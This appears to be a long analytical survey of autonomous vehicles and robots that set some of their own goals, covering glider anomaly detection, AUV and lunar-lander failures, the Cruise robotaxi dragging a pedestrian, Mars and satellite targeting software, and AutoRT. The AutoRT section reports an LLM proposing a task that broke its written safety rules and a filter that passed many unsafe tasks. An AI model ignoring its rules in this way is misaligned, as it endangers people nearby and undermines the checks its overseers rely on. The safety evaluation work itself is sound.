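The remora is a useful case for comparing a simulated hazard with the real one, because researchers have both a simulator that includes it and records from gliders that probably carried it. Kondrakunta and colleagues explain that on real vehicles an attached remora changes the buoyancy, and through it the forward speed. In their simulator, each remora halves the speed, so a vehicle that starts at speed v₀ and picks up n remoras travels at

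v = v₀ × (1/2)ⁿ.

With two remoras it has a quarter of its original speed, and with three an eighth.

The real records come from *General Anomaly Detection of Underwater Gliders Validated by Large-scale Deployment Datasets* (Yang, Lembke and colleagues, 2023), which studied four glider deployments off Georgia and Florida, including one at Gray's Reef. The vehicles were Slocum gliders, which need no propeller because they move by changing their buoyancy and centre of gravity. Together they travelled about 2,700 kilometres.

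| Glider | What the pilots and recovered data recorded | Suspected cause |
|---|---|---|
| Franklin, October 2022 | A change in roll, two aborts, surfacings up to 40 minutes late, and a slow climb although the buoyancy pump was near its upper limit | Remoras, or an obstruction on the left wing |
| USF-Sam, March 2023, Gray's Reef | Changes in roll and pitch, and a long period stuck at one depth | Remoras |
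| USF-Gansett, November 2021 | A sudden roll of 47 degrees, a pitch of 54 degrees and a heading change of more than 100 degrees, followed by a lasting tilt | Shark strike |
| USF-Stella, spring 2023 | Signs of several impacts, and a broken support rail for a wing | Repeated strikes |

In these records, the suspected remoras tilted the gliders, slowed their climb and held one at a particular depth, rather than simply halving their speed. These effects could matter more than lost time, because a glider has to surface to report its position. An agent that learned about remoras only from the simulator would expect to arrive late but might have no reason to expect trouble surfacing.

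The evidence for the cause also varies in strength. USF-Gansett came back with a bent wing, cut netting and gouges resembling tooth marks in an arc about 23 centimetres across, which are strong evidence of a shark strike. For Franklin, the pilots could not decide between remoras and an obstruction. They inferred the remoras on USF-Sam from the glider's movements, without seeing any.

This ambiguity is an example of the closed-list problem in a real ocean. Suppose an agent's event model contains remoras but not sharks, and a bent wing slows the vehicle. The agent would conclude that it had picked up a remora and adopt the goal of removing it. Moving backwards, which removes remoras in the simulator, would not straighten the wing, and a buoyancy-driven glider probably could not move that way at all.

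### Checking a glider alarm against pilots' notes

Yang and colleagues used an algorithm that detects abnormal speed without trying to identify its cause. A glider drifts with the current as well as moving under its own power, so its velocity is

ẋ = F + VΨ,

where F is the flow of the water, V is the glider's speed through it and Ψ is the direction of its heading. From the recorded track and headings, the algorithm estimates both F and V. It raises an alarm if V leaves the normal range, which the researchers set at 0.15 to 0.25 metres per second for all four gliders.

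This range limits what the algorithm can detect. A remora that halved a speed of 0.25 to 0.125 would trigger the alarm, but one that reduced it by 30% would leave it within the range, at 0.175. The paper also gives these gliders' usual speed as 0.25 to 0.35 metres per second, which barely overlaps with the range it treats as normal.

The researchers ran the algorithm on the full data downloaded after each mission, and the alarm times agreed well with the pilots' notes and the other instruments. For USF-Sam, the pilots had dated the remora attachment to 11 or 12 March, and the alarm came at about 20:00 on 11 March. For USF-Gansett, the estimated speed left the normal range at about 22:00, half an hour before the instruments recorded the violent roll from the strike at 22:32. This gap suggests that the method can time an event to within an hour or so, but not to the minute.

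To see how the algorithm would perform during a mission, Yang and colleagues repeated the test for USF-Sam using only the data it had sent ashore when it surfaced. These files may contain fewer than 30 variables, compared with about 3,000 in the full record stored on the vehicle. The alarm came at about 03:00 on 12 March, seven hours later than with the full record. A glider moving at 0.25 metres per second travels more than six kilometres in that time.

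#### A false-alarm check that cannot reject an alarm

A strong current can make a healthy glider appear faulty, so the algorithm has a second step. It compares its own estimate of the flow, F_L, with the glider's estimate, F_M, by calculating

p = ‖F_M − F_L‖ / (2 × the larger of the two maximum flow speeds so far).

If p exceeds a threshold, the algorithm treats the alarm as probably false. The researchers set the threshold at 1.0 for all four gliders. But the difference between two flows can't exceed the sum of their speeds, and that sum can't exceed twice the greater maximum. So p can't exceed 1, and the check can never reject an alarm at this setting. Yang and colleagues also plotted the two flow estimates and found them close, which supports these particular alarms.

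The four deployments also do not show how often the algorithm misses anomalies or raises false alarms. The researchers chose deployments in which something had gone wrong and compared the algorithm's detections with times that the glider teams had already identified. Even if the four were a random sample of anomalies, detecting all of them would be compatible with a miss rate of up to 53%. Estimating the false alarm rate would also require running the algorithm on many uneventful missions. The pilots' notes are an imperfect standard too, since Yang and colleagues acknowledge that pilots cannot conclusively confirm their suspicions during a mission.

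### An AUV that could not pull up

In September 2013, an AUV called Tethys sank nose first to the bottom of Monterey Bay and stayed underwater for 27 hours. Raanan, Bellingham and colleagues reconstruct the failure in *A Real-time Vertical Plane Flight Anomaly Detection System*. Tethys tilts itself by sliding its battery pack forwards or backwards. The screw that moves the battery failed while the vehicle was at the surface, which made it extremely nose-heavy.

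On the next dive, Tethys pitched down by more than 30 degrees. The controller moved the tail fins to their limit to bring the nose up, but they could not generate enough lift. About 53 minutes after the dive began, with the vehicle already on the seabed, the fault-protection software identified a vertical control failure. It inflated the buoyancy system and released an emergency weight, but the vehicle's steep angle and propulsion kept it from surfacing. Tethys kept trying to surface until it washed up on a beach eight kilometres away.

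Tethys did not run a GDA agent, but its software followed similar steps. It had expectations about how the vehicle should climb, detected that the vehicle was not climbing, and gave priority to surfacing. Its explanation, that vertical control had failed, was correct but incomplete, and surfacing was the right goal. The emergency actions failed because they did not suit a vehicle with its weight in the wrong place. A better goal would not have helped without a plan that accounted for the shifted battery.

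#### Detecting a fault without naming it

The team then developed a detector that compares the vehicle's commanded motion with its actual motion. It reports an anomaly if, for three consecutive five-second periods, the fins are set to bring the nose up but the vehicle remains steeply nose-down or keeps sinking. The detector needs records of normal flight but no list of possible faults. When the team ran it on the data from the accident, it raised an alarm about one minute into the final dive. That would have left more time to respond, though the designers already knew about the accident when they built the detector.

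Raanan and colleagues also tested the detector at sea in early 2015, on a sister vehicle, Daphne. In rough water, Daphne released its emergency weight to improve its satellite connection. On the following dives its tail was too buoyant and it pitched down by more than 40 degrees. The detector reported this, although the vehicle was not in danger. The engineers worked out that the buoyancy system was pumping too slowly and decided to change it.

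A month later, the fin angle that Daphne needed to stay balanced, which should have remained constant, rose from 2.9 to 4.5 degrees within 24 hours. Daphne's software reported the change to shore. After recovering the vehicle, people tested it and found wear in the mechanism that shifts the battery, the same system that had failed on Tethys. For hazards that nobody has listed, having software report a change and people diagnose it has a better record than automatic explanation, but it depends on getting the vehicle back.

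### A lunar lander and a robotaxi

In two accidents in 2023, software acted on a wrong explanation and no one could intervene in time. In April, the Japanese company ispace attempted its first landing on the Moon. According to ispace's analysis, published the following month, the lander passed over the rim of a crater, where the ground drops by about three kilometres. The sensor correctly measured a sharp rise in altitude, but the reading differed from the software's own estimate by more than the designers had allowed for, so the software classified the sensor as faulty and ignored it from then on.

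The lander completed its descent according to its own estimate and slowed down for touchdown while it was still about five kilometres above the surface. It continued to descend slowly until it ran out of propellant and fell. The filter would have protected the lander from a faulty sensor, which is why the designers had added it. ispace had changed the landing site after the main design review, and its simulations did not adequately cover the terrain along the new route. The tests therefore left out the crater, even though it was visible on the Moon.

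The second accident happened in San Francisco on 2 October. A car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise. The taxi braked but also hit her. Cruise commissioned the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate, and the engineering firm Exponent to examine the technical causes. Their reports, published in January 2024, found that the taxi's software had wrongly classified the collision as a side impact. The taxi was designed to pull over out of traffic after a side impact, so it did this with the pedestrian beneath it and dragged her about six metres.

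Pulling over is usually a sensible fallback, because a car that stops in a traffic lane can cause another collision. In this accident, the software's model did not include a person under the car. In November 2023, Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars to change how the cars respond after a collision.

Neither system ran a GDA agent. The table sets both accidents beside the GDA cycle.

| Step | ispace lander | Cruise taxi |
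|---|---|---|
| Expectation | The altitude will stay close to the software's estimate | The road ahead will remain clear enough to drive |
| Discrepancy | The measured altitude rises by about three kilometres | The car detects a collision |
| Explanation | The sensor is faulty | Something has hit the side of the car |
| What really happened | The ground dropped away | The car hit a pedestrian, who was then beneath it |
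| Next goal or action | Continue the landing without the sensor | Pull over to the side of the road |

The comparison fits the lander well up to the last step. Its software made a prediction, found a mismatch and attributed it to a cause, but then mistakenly kept its original goal. The filter also had only one possible cause to choose from. A GDA agent with a terrain event in its model could have considered a second explanation. But engineers who had thought of adding that event would probably have corrected the filter too, so goal reasoning alone would not have supplied the missing idea.

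For the taxi, the comparison fails at an earlier step. The expectation in the table is a reconstruction, because the software classified the impact from sensor data and did not need to compare a planned state with an observed one. Frontal collisions were also among the cases it could handle, so part of the failure was a wrong choice from an adequate list, which is closer to a sensing error than to an event missing from the model. The change of action fits the comparison better. Like the AUV that retreats from a ping, the car suspended its trip and did what a designer had prescribed for the situation the software had inferred.

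ispace lost a second lander in June 2025, but that accident does not repeat the pattern. The company's analysis found that the instrument measuring the distance to the ground had produced valid readings too late for the lander to slow down sufficiently. In 2023 the software had a correct altitude and rejected it, while in 2025 it had to wait for one.

### What accident reports leave out

An investigation can show that a sequence of errors is possible, and often how each step led to the next, but not how frequently the sequence occurs, because that requires a count of all the occasions on which it might have happened. Raanan and colleagues report that about half of the failures that led to the temporary loss of one of their AUVs involved parts that control vertical movement. They had operated the vehicles for thousands of hours, but do not give the number of losses. Half could mean two out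 of four or 20 out of 40, and the failure rate would be ten times as high in the second case.

Reports also concentrate on wrong explanations that did visible harm. If an AUV mistakes a bent wing for a remora, tries to shake it off and then returns slowly, there is no accident to investigate. Engineers who later find the bent wing may repair it without checking how the agent had explained the problem. Accident records therefore can't show whether wrong explanations that only slow a mission are hundreds of times more common than those that cause accidents, or much rarer.

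These accidents also can't show whether a GDA agent would have done better. An agent might have questioned the lander's explanation that a sensor was faulty, or it might have accepted that explanation and also changed its goal unnecessarily. Investigators would have to run the competing software on the recorded sensor data to compare designs, and the recording would stop being valid once the new software steered the vehicle differently.

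Operators could collect much of the missing evidence without waiting for accidents. A goal-driven vehicle can log each discrepancy, the explanation it chose and the goal that followed. Engineers would then have to establish the true cause of each discrepancy after every mission, including successful ones, and count how often the vehicle's explanation matched it. The glider teams already do part of this when they compare their notes with the recovered data, but the comparisons they have published so far are for missions on which they knew something had gone wrong.

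## Spacecraft, rovers and ocean vehicles that choose some of their own goals

A log of a vehicle's choices needs to cover hundreds of them to be useful, and the longest logs come from a satellite and from Mars rovers. None of these ran a goal-driven autonomy (GDA) agent. The Autonomous Sciencecraft Experiment (ASE) began running on the satellite Earth Observing-1 (EO-1) in 2003, and rovers have selected some of their own targets since 2010. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) developed both systems and published most of the figures about them, so most of the evidence is not independent.

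### What each system may choose

Chien, Sherwood and colleagues (2005), in *Using Autonomy Flight Software to Improve Science Return on Earth Observing One*, use Mount Etna to explain ASE. Scientists send the satellite a list of places to watch. The onboard planner, CASPER, schedules an image of Etna, and a detection program searches the infrared part of the image for hot spots. If the program finds fresh lava, it gives CASPER the new goal of photographing Etna again. If it finds nothing, the satellite does not need to send the image to the ground. When the satellite detects a flood, the new goal can be to photograph neighbouring areas on a later orbit.

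These goals come from triggers that scientists wrote, much as the AUV's retreat comes from a rule about pings. Some triggers compare a new image with an earlier one, which is close to detecting a discrepancy. Scientists wrote the first detectors by hand and later trained better ones for snow, water and ice on images they had labelled.

A new goal may not fit the existing schedule. If two observations together need more power than the satellite has, CASPER records a conflict and tries a repair, such as moving or deleting one of them. It repeats this until no conflicts remain. CASPER could therefore move or delete an observation that people requested to make room for one that the satellite requested.

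The AEGIS software (Autonomous Exploration for Gathering Increased Science) chooses which rocks Mars rovers measure. Operators normally send commands once per Martian day, so after a drive a rover may wait for hours in a place nobody on Earth has seen. AEGIS takes a picture with the navigation camera, traces edges to find rocks, and ranks them by properties such as size, brightness, shape and distance. On the Perseverance rover, the SuperCam instrument then fires a laser at the top-ranked rock to determine its composition.

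Scientists control the ranking. The default settings favour light-coloured rock that is still where it formed (Francis, Estlin and colleagues, 2024, *AEGIS Autonomous Targeting for the SuperCam Instrument*). The team also decides whether AEGIS runs after a particular drive and where the camera points.

Dynamic targeting gives a satellite a narrower choice and much less time to make it. JPL's *How NASA Is Testing AI to Make Earth-Observing Satellites Smarter* (2025) describes the first test, on a briefcase-sized satellite called CogniSAT-6. The satellite tilts forward and photographs the ground about 500 kilometres ahead. A program identifies clouds in the picture, and the satellite points its camera at a clear area or cancels the image. This takes 60 to 90 seconds, whereas ASE needed about an hour to analyse an image and respond, according to Tech Briefs. The goal is always a clear image,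 and the satellite chooses only whether and where to take it.

T-REX (Teleo-Reactive Executive) made similar choices on a propeller-driven autonomous underwater vehicle (AUV). Researchers at the Monterey Bay Aquarium Research Institute developed it in the late 2000s. It divides control among several planners that work on different timescales, from the whole mission down to the next manoeuvre. Scientists supplied the survey goals and described the features that interested them, such as a layer of suspended sediment. During the survey, T-REX estimated whether the AUV was inside such a feature and could trigger its water samplers there. The AUV could not empty a full sampler at sea, so triggering one on a false detection left fewer for the rest of the mission.

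### Checks between choice and action

EO-1 cost over $100 million, and ASE's designers put several checks between a new goal and the hardware. For example, sunlight could damage the instruments if the satellite turned towards the sun with their covers open. Chien and colleagues list four safeguards against this:

1. Operations staff check the satellite's orientation for periods when the covers are open.
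2. CASPER schedules turns only for times when the covers are closed.
3. The program that carries out the plan, SCL, blocks a turn if a cover is open.
4. The satellite's original flight software puts it into a safe state if open instruments point near the sun.

The second and third checks are not fully independent, because the team generated many of SCL's checks automatically from CASPER's model. This prevents copying errors, but any mistake in the model passes into the generated checks, so they can't reveal it. The flight software was separate from ASE and ran on a different processor, so it was a better safeguard against errors in the model.

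AEGIS rejects any target that would require SuperCam to point too close to the sun or fire its laser at the rover. The rover's own software then checks each command again. A target also becomes invalid if the rover or its arm moves before the measurement, because the arm might then be in the laser's path.

#### Testing new versions

Each version of ASE typically had to pass about 100 system tests on workstations before moving on to more realistic test equipment. Investigating every anomaly could take several hundred runs, and testing lasted weeks or months. Chien, Sherwood and colleagues report in *Lessons Learned from Autonomous Sciencecraft Experiment* that this effort was invaluable for early versions but brought little benefit for later ones. Because resources were limited, they began to test mainly what they had changed.

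That was reasonable for a system with a stable design and independent fault protection. But a small change to a planner can affect distant parts of its behaviour, so testing only the changed part may miss an unwanted new interaction. Flight tests still revealed errors. The team could then work around an error, patch the software, or wait for the next major release, which took three weeks to upload and several days to check. The team uploaded only four versions in about 18 months.

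### How often the choices were good

By April 2005, ASE had acquired more than 1,500 science images and had once run for three weeks without interruption, and the operations team had adopted it for routine work. EO-1 remained in service until spring 2017. JPL gives final totals of 1,470 science scenarios and 257 positive triggers, so the software detected an event in about 17% of scenarios. Because the satellite took 67,104 images, the observations that ASE chose on its own to add were probably a small share of the satellite's work.

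The trigger totals do not separate real eruptions from false detections. Missed events are even harder to count, because if ASE failed to detect fresh lava and the satellite discarded the image, scientists might never have learned of the mistake. They could estimate the miss rate by downloading a random sample of the images that the software classified as uninteresting.

The planner's decisions were easier to trace. CASPER sent regular status packets of up to 248 bytes, which recorded each conflict, the repair it chose, and any difference between the predicted and actual state of the satellite. For instance, if an instrument ran a few seconds longer than planned, it used more memory than CASPER had predicted. Engineers could feed these records into a copy of the system on the ground and reproduce its decisions. The packets omitted the repairs CASPER rejected, but separate log files contained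 them.

The best evidence about the quality of a system's choices comes from AEGIS, because scientists can compare the target it selected with the kind of rock they wanted. *AEGIS autonomous targeting for ChemCam on Mars Science Laboratory* (2017) reports that the Curiosity rover selected the preferred material over 93% of the time during 2.5 kilometres of driving. Targeting without image analysis would have achieved about 24%. A later JPL tally covering the first four years gives rates of more than 86% with AEGIS and less than 20% without it.

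Blind targeting, which aims at a fixed angle without looking at the scene, is an easy baseline to beat. But it was the rover's realistic alternative after a drive, so the comparison measures a real benefit. JPL also reports that Curiosity's laser measurements rose from an average of 255 to 311 shots per Martian day. It calls this a 25% increase, although the two figures give 22%.

By 11 May 2026, AEGIS had selected 596 targets on Curiosity and 293 on Perseverance. During one 83-day stretch of driving, it chose 56 of the 112 rocks that Perseverance's SuperCam measured. Its mistakes were mostly mild. Where rocks were sparse or the ground was rough, it sometimes selected loose soil, which scientists also study occasionally. After one drive, the sun was in the camera's view and AEGIS found no usable target. The team prevented this on later drives by pointing the camera in another direction.

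No AEGIS command on Perseverance has triggered the rover's own safety protections. If each of the 293 targets counts as an independent trial, the 95% upper bound on the rate of such events is about 1%. The same bound on the Iver2's failure rate, from six trials in the water, is 39%. The real bound for AEGIS is somewhat higher, because one picture can supply several targets, and those are not independent. Triggering the protections would lose an observation but would not damage the rover, so the rate of actual harm should be lower than the rate of triggering.

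Dynamic targeting has a much shorter history. JPL (2025) dates the demonstration to July to September 2025, and the satellite had completed eight flight tests by the end of August. The steep forward view unexpectedly misaligned the camera's colour bands, and the first cloud detectors relied on several of them, so engineers switched to a detector that needed only one. In its announcement, JPL treats cloud avoidance as proven but does not report how often the detector was right. To measure this, the team would have to count both the clear scenes the satellite skipped and the cloudy ones it photographed.

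### Gliders that chose routes

In a much longer trial at sea, described in *Online Navigation Planning for Long-term Autonomous Operation of Underwater Gliders*, Darvariu, Reed and colleagues (2026) tested a system called GALE on three Slocum gliders in the North Sea. Each glider sampled the water while travelling back and forth between two points set by scientists. GALE chose the direction of each dive but never the points. In the notation of goal transformation, β kept returning the scientists' goal, and only the plan changed.

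The gliders surfaced every three or four hours and floated for five to ten minutes while they sent data. During that time, a planner on shore took the glider's position and the latest forecast of the currents and searched through possible sequences of dives. The cost of a dive was its duration,

C = τₜ₊₁ − τₜ,

where τₜ is the time at which the dive starts and τₜ₊₁ the time at which the glider surfaces. The planner looked for the first dive with the lowest expected total time to the goal. It chose among five directions in one campaign and seven in the other.

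The planner predicted where a dive would end using a simulator that added random errors to the forecast and to the glider's motion. The team adjusted the simulator until its predictions fitted earlier dives in the same regions. They then compared predicted and real surfacing positions during the new deployments, a test the Boston Harbor study did not include.

| | MOGli | eSWEETS³ North | eSWEETS³ South |
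|---|---|---|---|
| Days counted | 42 | 27 | 22 |
| Distance travelled | 665 km | 173 km | 207 km |
| Average length of a dive | 2.7 km | 5.7 km | 4.7 km |
| Average error in predicted surfacing position | 1.4 km | 1.6 km | 1.1 km |
| Average time between points, heading straight for the goal | 23.1 hours | 40.4 hours | 21.4 hours |
| Average time between points, with the planner | 22.7 hours | 28.9 hours | 26.8 hours |
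| Average path, heading straight for the goal | 22.6 km | 49.1 km | 29.3 km |
| Average path, with the planner | 20.5 km | 38.4 km | 33.0 km |

The totals of about three months and 1,000 kilometres combine all three gliders' work and include periods when GALE simply aimed for the goal as a baseline. For MOGli, the prediction error was more than half the length of an average dive. The planner could still be useful because each surfacing provided a new satellite position, so errors did not accumulate from one dive to the next.

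The planner was faster on average in two deployments and slower in the third. Darvariu and colleagues compared three measures in three deployments, and only one of the nine differences was statistically significant, a 9.55% reduction in MOGli's path length (p = 0.041). (The rounded averages in the table give about 9%.) If there were no real effect, nine independent comparisons would have about a 37% chance (1 − 0.95⁹) of producing at least one result below 0.05. The measures were not independent, so this is only a rough guide, but the result needs confirmation.

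The two methods were also tested in different currents. On MOGli, the methods alternated after each round trip, but the other two gliders used the baseline for about two weeks and then the planner for a similar period. A change in the tides could explain part of the large improvement in the north and part of the loss in the south. Darvariu and colleagues present the field results as support for their simulations, in which the planner reduced average travel time in every scenario.

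#### What the gliders did when something went wrong

Strong tides could carry the two eSWEETS³ gliders into a wind farm or shipping lanes, so the team defined a safety area around each route. When a glider surfaced outside its area, a fixed rule replaced the planner and sent the glider towards the centre. This happened 27 times in the north and four times in the south. The rule is the part of the system most like a GDA agent, because it suspends one destination and sets another.

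Communication was also unreliable. About 89% of instruction transfers succeeded in preliminary deployments, and they failed more often in bad weather, so the system sent backup waypoints that would last about a day. Old instructions could still turn a glider back towards a point it had already passed. This was a greater problem for the planner than for the baseline because the planner's routes often steered away from the goal to compensate for currents.

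GALE also sometimes counted a goal as reached while the glider was still under water, based on a position estimate that could be inaccurate. This happened for 46% of the goals counted as reached in the eSWEETS³ deployments. The glider surfaced within the required distance for only 32%. For the other 22%, it had covered at least 90% of the route before drifting out of the safety area, and the system moved on to the next goal.

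The study mainly provides evidence about routine navigation. Before fitting the simulator, the team removed dives that had ended abnormally or looked like outliers, nearly 20% of the data for MOGli and about 5% for the others. It also excluded some crossings from the comparison, such as those in which an anomaly had aborted a dive. These exclusions make sense in a test of route planning, but a planner that relies on a simulator fitted to normal dives cannot account for the kinds of damage that pilots found on gliders off Georgia and Florida.

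Pilots introduced GALE gradually. At first it received data from a real glider but sent its instructions to a folder where people could inspect them. Pilots then transferred the approved instructions by hand. Later they let GALE control the glider during working hours, and finally around the clock. A GDA agent could go through the same stages, with people reviewing its proposed goals before any vehicle acts on them.

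### Limited choices or easy surroundings?

| System | What it may choose | Who sets the options | Main checks | Use | Measured result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASE | Which scenes to photograph again and which images to discard | Scientists, through target lists and detectors | Operations staff, planner, SCL and flight software | 2003 to 2017 | 257 triggers in 1,470 scenarios |
| AEGIS | Which rock to measure | Scientists, through ranking criteria | Its own sun and collision checks, then the rover's | Curiosity since 2016, Perseverance since 2022 | 889 targets; over 86% preferred in Curiosity's first four years |
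| Dynamic targeting | Whether and where to take an image | Engineers, through the cloud detector | Pointing angles calculated beforehand | July to September 2025 | Eight flight tests by the end of August |
| T-REX | When to take water samples during a survey | Scientists and engineers | Planning constraints and the AUV's own controller | AUV missions from the late 2000s | Sampling inside features it detected |
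| GALE | Direction of each dive, but not the goal | Planner's designers | Approved dive settings, safety areas and backup waypoints | 91 glider-days in 2025 | Faster than the baseline in two of three deployments |

These systems may have worked because their choices were few, mostly reversible and subject to checks. They may also have worked because choosing a target in space or on Mars is fairly simple, even though both places are hard on machinery. A satellite's orbit is predictable, software can calculate the sun's position, and a rock stays where it is while AEGIS analyses the picture. Neither ASE nor AEGIS had to predict another vessel's movements.

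The designers created some of this simplicity. AEGIS measures rocks from a parked rover and abandons its targets if the rover moves, so it never has to handle a scene that changes as it drives. The two explanations therefore overlap, but differences within each case help to separate them. AEGIS picked loose soil more often where there were few rocks, and bad lighting once left it without a target. Harder surroundings made its choices worse, but each poor choice wasted only a measurement. The gliders drifted out of their safety area much more often in the north than in the south, although the planner and recovery rule were the same in both places.

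So the surroundings strongly influenced how often a system needed correcting, and the limits on its choices determined how serious a mistake would be. Restricting a system to a few options is not enough to prevent serious mistakes. The Cruise taxi also had few possible responses to a collision, but pulling over did irreversible harm to the person beneath it, and the software had no check for that.

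The value of the checks is harder to measure. AEGIS never triggered the rover's protections, perhaps because its own filter removed dangerous targets or perhaps because few appeared. The number of targets the filter rejected would help to distinguish these explanations, but Francis and colleagues do not report it. The comparable count for the gliders is 31 interventions by the safety rule.

The AUV that retreats from a ping also chooses from a short list, but a needless retreat leaves it in a different place, with less battery charge and perhaps nearer to other vessels, and it has to make its next choice from there. If ASE needlessly photographs Etna a second time, the satellite loses one observation and stays on the same orbit. The records from EO-1 and Mars are therefore much stronger evidence for letting a vehicle choose what to observe than for letting it choose where to go.

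## Robots whose goals come from language models

AEGIS and the satellite software choose from options that scientists wrote down in advance. A language model can propose new tasks, because it can turn a description of almost any scene into a list of things to do there. Large language models (LLMs) generate text from a written prompt, and vision-language models (VLMs) also accept images. Most evidence about robots that get tasks this way comes from robotic arms and humanoids working indoors near people.

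### From a camera image to a task

Ahn, Dwibedi and colleagues (2024), in *AutoRT*, describe a Google DeepMind system in which robots proposed their own tasks to collect training data. Each robot had one arm, a camera and usually a wheeled base. It worked in a cycle:

1. Exploration. The robot drives to a place where its map shows objects it may be able to handle.
2. Description. A VLM describes the camera image in words and names five objects, such as soap, a napkin and a sponge.
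3. Proposal. An LLM receives the description, a list of rules and sometimes a theme, such as gardening. It returns up to ten tasks.
4. Filtering. A second prompt asks an LLM to match each task with a controller or reject it with a reason. One worked example in the prompt rejects peeling a banana, because that takes two arms.
5. Execution. The system picks a suitable task at random and passes it to the controller. This may be a human operator, a scripted grasping program or RT-2, a learned model that turns images and instructions into movements.

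The system then scores how much the recording differs from earlier ones and starts again.

| Step | GDA agent on the Iver2 | AutoRT |
|---|---|---|
| What prompts a new goal | A discrepancy | Arrival at a new scene, or the end of the last task |
| Description of the world | Fixed facts, such as "active ping" | Free text and five named objects |
| Explanation | A search through the event model | None |
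| Source of the goal | A hand-written rule | An LLM's proposal, within written rules |
| Choice between goals | Highest priority first | Random choice among accepted tasks |
| Checks during execution | Expectations for each action | Force limits and a human supervisor |

AutoRT formulates goals in response to opportunities, rather than surprises as a GDA agent does. It has no expectations, so it cannot detect that something has gone wrong and change its goal in response. Choosing goals at random suits collecting varied data, but it would be a poor way for an AUV to decide whether to retreat.

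Ahn and colleagues measured what the LLM adds to goal formulation by comparing it with a program that paired a random verb with a visible object. Over 75 tasks in five scenes, 83% of the LLM's tasks were feasible, compared with 52% of the program's, which included combinations such as "open keyboard". Adding a theme to the prompt raised the share of the LLM's tasks that fitted the theme from 28% to 61%, but feasibility fell slightly, to 77%.

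### Rules written in English

In AutoRT, the model's prompt includes a robot constitution, a list of rules in ordinary language. Three foundational rules adapt Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. Safety rules forbid tasks that involve living things, sharp objects or electrical objects. Embodiment rules cover the robot's limits, such as its single arm and the weight it can lift.

Asimov's first law also forbids a robot to let someone come to harm through inaction. Ahn and colleagues removed that part because their robots could do little to prevent harm. They also ranked the robot's safety above obedience, because people might ask it to do something that would damage it.

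Unlike the rules that generated the Iver2's goals, AutoRT's rules only restrict goals that the LLM generates. They are also open to interpretation. The ban on tasks involving living things, read literally, would cover plants, yet a worked example in the filter's prompt allows watering them. The exception is sensible, but an engineer could not have predicted it from the rule alone.

The LLM didn't always follow the clearer rules either. When the theme was cleaning up a mess, one of its proposals was to unplug a cable from the electronics on a desk, despite the rule about electrical objects. This proposal came from a test of the third step, before any filtering.

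### Seven months in four buildings

AutoRT ran for about seven months in four office buildings and collected about 77,000 trials with more than 6,650 different instructions. It used 53 robots in total, with just over 20 running at once at its peak.

| Controller | Trials | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Scripted grasping program | 73,293 | 21% |
| Human operator | 3,060 | 82% |
| RT-2 | 936 | 4.7% |

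The scripted program, which can only pick things up, carried out about 95% of the trials, so in most trials the robot could choose only which object to pick up when setting its own goal. A human operator usually handled the more inventive tasks.

Google DeepMind's *Shaping the future of advanced robotics* (2024) acknowledges that prompting and self-criticism cannot guarantee safety. The robots therefore stopped if the force on a joint exceeded a threshold, and they had to stay inside a set area. A supervisor with a stop switch kept every robot in view unless a barrier surrounded the workspace. One person usually watched three to five mobile robots, or up to eight stationary ones. Staff removed dangerous objects from the rooms beforehand.

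Google DeepMind's description of the operation as safe applies to the whole arrangement, including the people and the cleared rooms. It does not show how the robots would have behaved with only the constitution to restrain them. Knowing how often a supervisor or a force limit stopped a robot would help to separate the effects of those safeguards from the constitution's.

### How many bad tasks the filter caught

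To test the filter, Ahn and colleagues labelled all 259 tasks the LLM had proposed in a sample of 64 scenes. They judged 31 of them unsafe or impossible. The filter rejected 17 of these 31 (55%) and let 14 through. It also rejected 28 acceptable tasks. Of the tasks that passed the filter, 93% were acceptable, compared with 88% before filtering.

The sample had only 31 bad tasks, so the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 70%. All 14 errors were tasks meant for human operators, who refused them. The prompt for those tasks asked for complex and creative movements, which probably made bad proposals more likely. A fleet without operators would have lacked the most effective check on its most adventurous proposals.

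A second experiment used five scenes with people, sharp items and lifelike toy animals. The researchers varied the prompt for proposing tasks and the prompt for filtering them. The table shows what share of the tasks that passed the filter were safe and feasible.

| Filter | Proposal prompt asks for unsafe tasks | Proposal prompt has no rules | Proposal prompt has the constitution |
|---|---|---|---|
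| No filter | 27% | 18% | 70% |
| Filter without the constitution | 26% | 15% | 67% |
| Filter with the constitution | 87% | 57% | 83% |

The constitution's written rules clearly mattered, since a filter without them made almost no difference. But even with the rules in both prompts, 5 of the 30 tasks that passed the filter were unsuitable.

The filter with the constitution rejected 94% of the bad tasks when the proposal prompt had asked for unsafe ones, but only 67% when that prompt also contained the constitution. A likely reason is that including the constitution in the proposal prompt removes the obvious violations and leaves those that are hard for an LLM to recognise, so a second LLM with the same rules tends to miss them too. Multiplying the two failure rates as if they were independent would therefore underestimate the risk. The same problem arose on Earth Observing-1, where the planner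 and many of the checks on it used the same model.

### The systems that followed

In July 2026, Google DeepMind released a set of models that do the work of AutoRT's components much better. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes a vision-language-action model (VLA), which turns images and instructions into movement, and Gemini Robotics ER 2, a reasoning model that directs the VLA. The VLA can make a humanoid robot walk, crouch and use five-fingered hands.

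In these systems, a person gives the robot a task, such as putting a watering can in a particular bin. ER 2 works out the steps, passes them to the VLA and tracks their progress. The robot therefore chooses the subgoals but not the overall goal. *A Taxonomy of Cognitive Capability Gaps in Generative and Agentic AI* (Akinrele, Penchala and colleagues, 2026) finds that current AI agents also depend on outside instructions and struggle to maintain goals over long periods.

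*RoboClaw* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) follows AutoRT's original purpose, data collection, more closely. It uses a single VLM-driven controller to gather data, train the robot's skills and carry out tasks, partly so that people don't have to keep resetting the scene by hand.

#### Monitoring and recovery

Newer systems have also added the monitoring that AutoRT lacked. *VoLo* (2026) presents an agent in which a VLM checks the latest camera image while the robot moves and chooses whether to continue, go on to the next subgoal, or recover from a problem. If it needs more time to reason mid-task, it holds the robot still. This resembles the GDA cycle, but the VLM judges from the image whether something is wrong instead of comparing named facts against a tolerance. Recovery also serves the original task, so the agent is closer to replanning than to adopting a new goal.

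How well this monitoring works depends on how accurately the model can tell what stage a task has reached. Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, report that ER 2 assigned video frames to the correct fifth of a task 57.4% of the time, compared with about 20% for guessing. Some errors may be harmless, such as placing a task at 41% complete when it is at 39%. ER 2 identified the moment when an event occurs, such as when to stop pouring coffee, with 91.3% accuracy and an average error of 0.96 seconds. These figures come from the developer's own tests.

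#### A fixed list of actions

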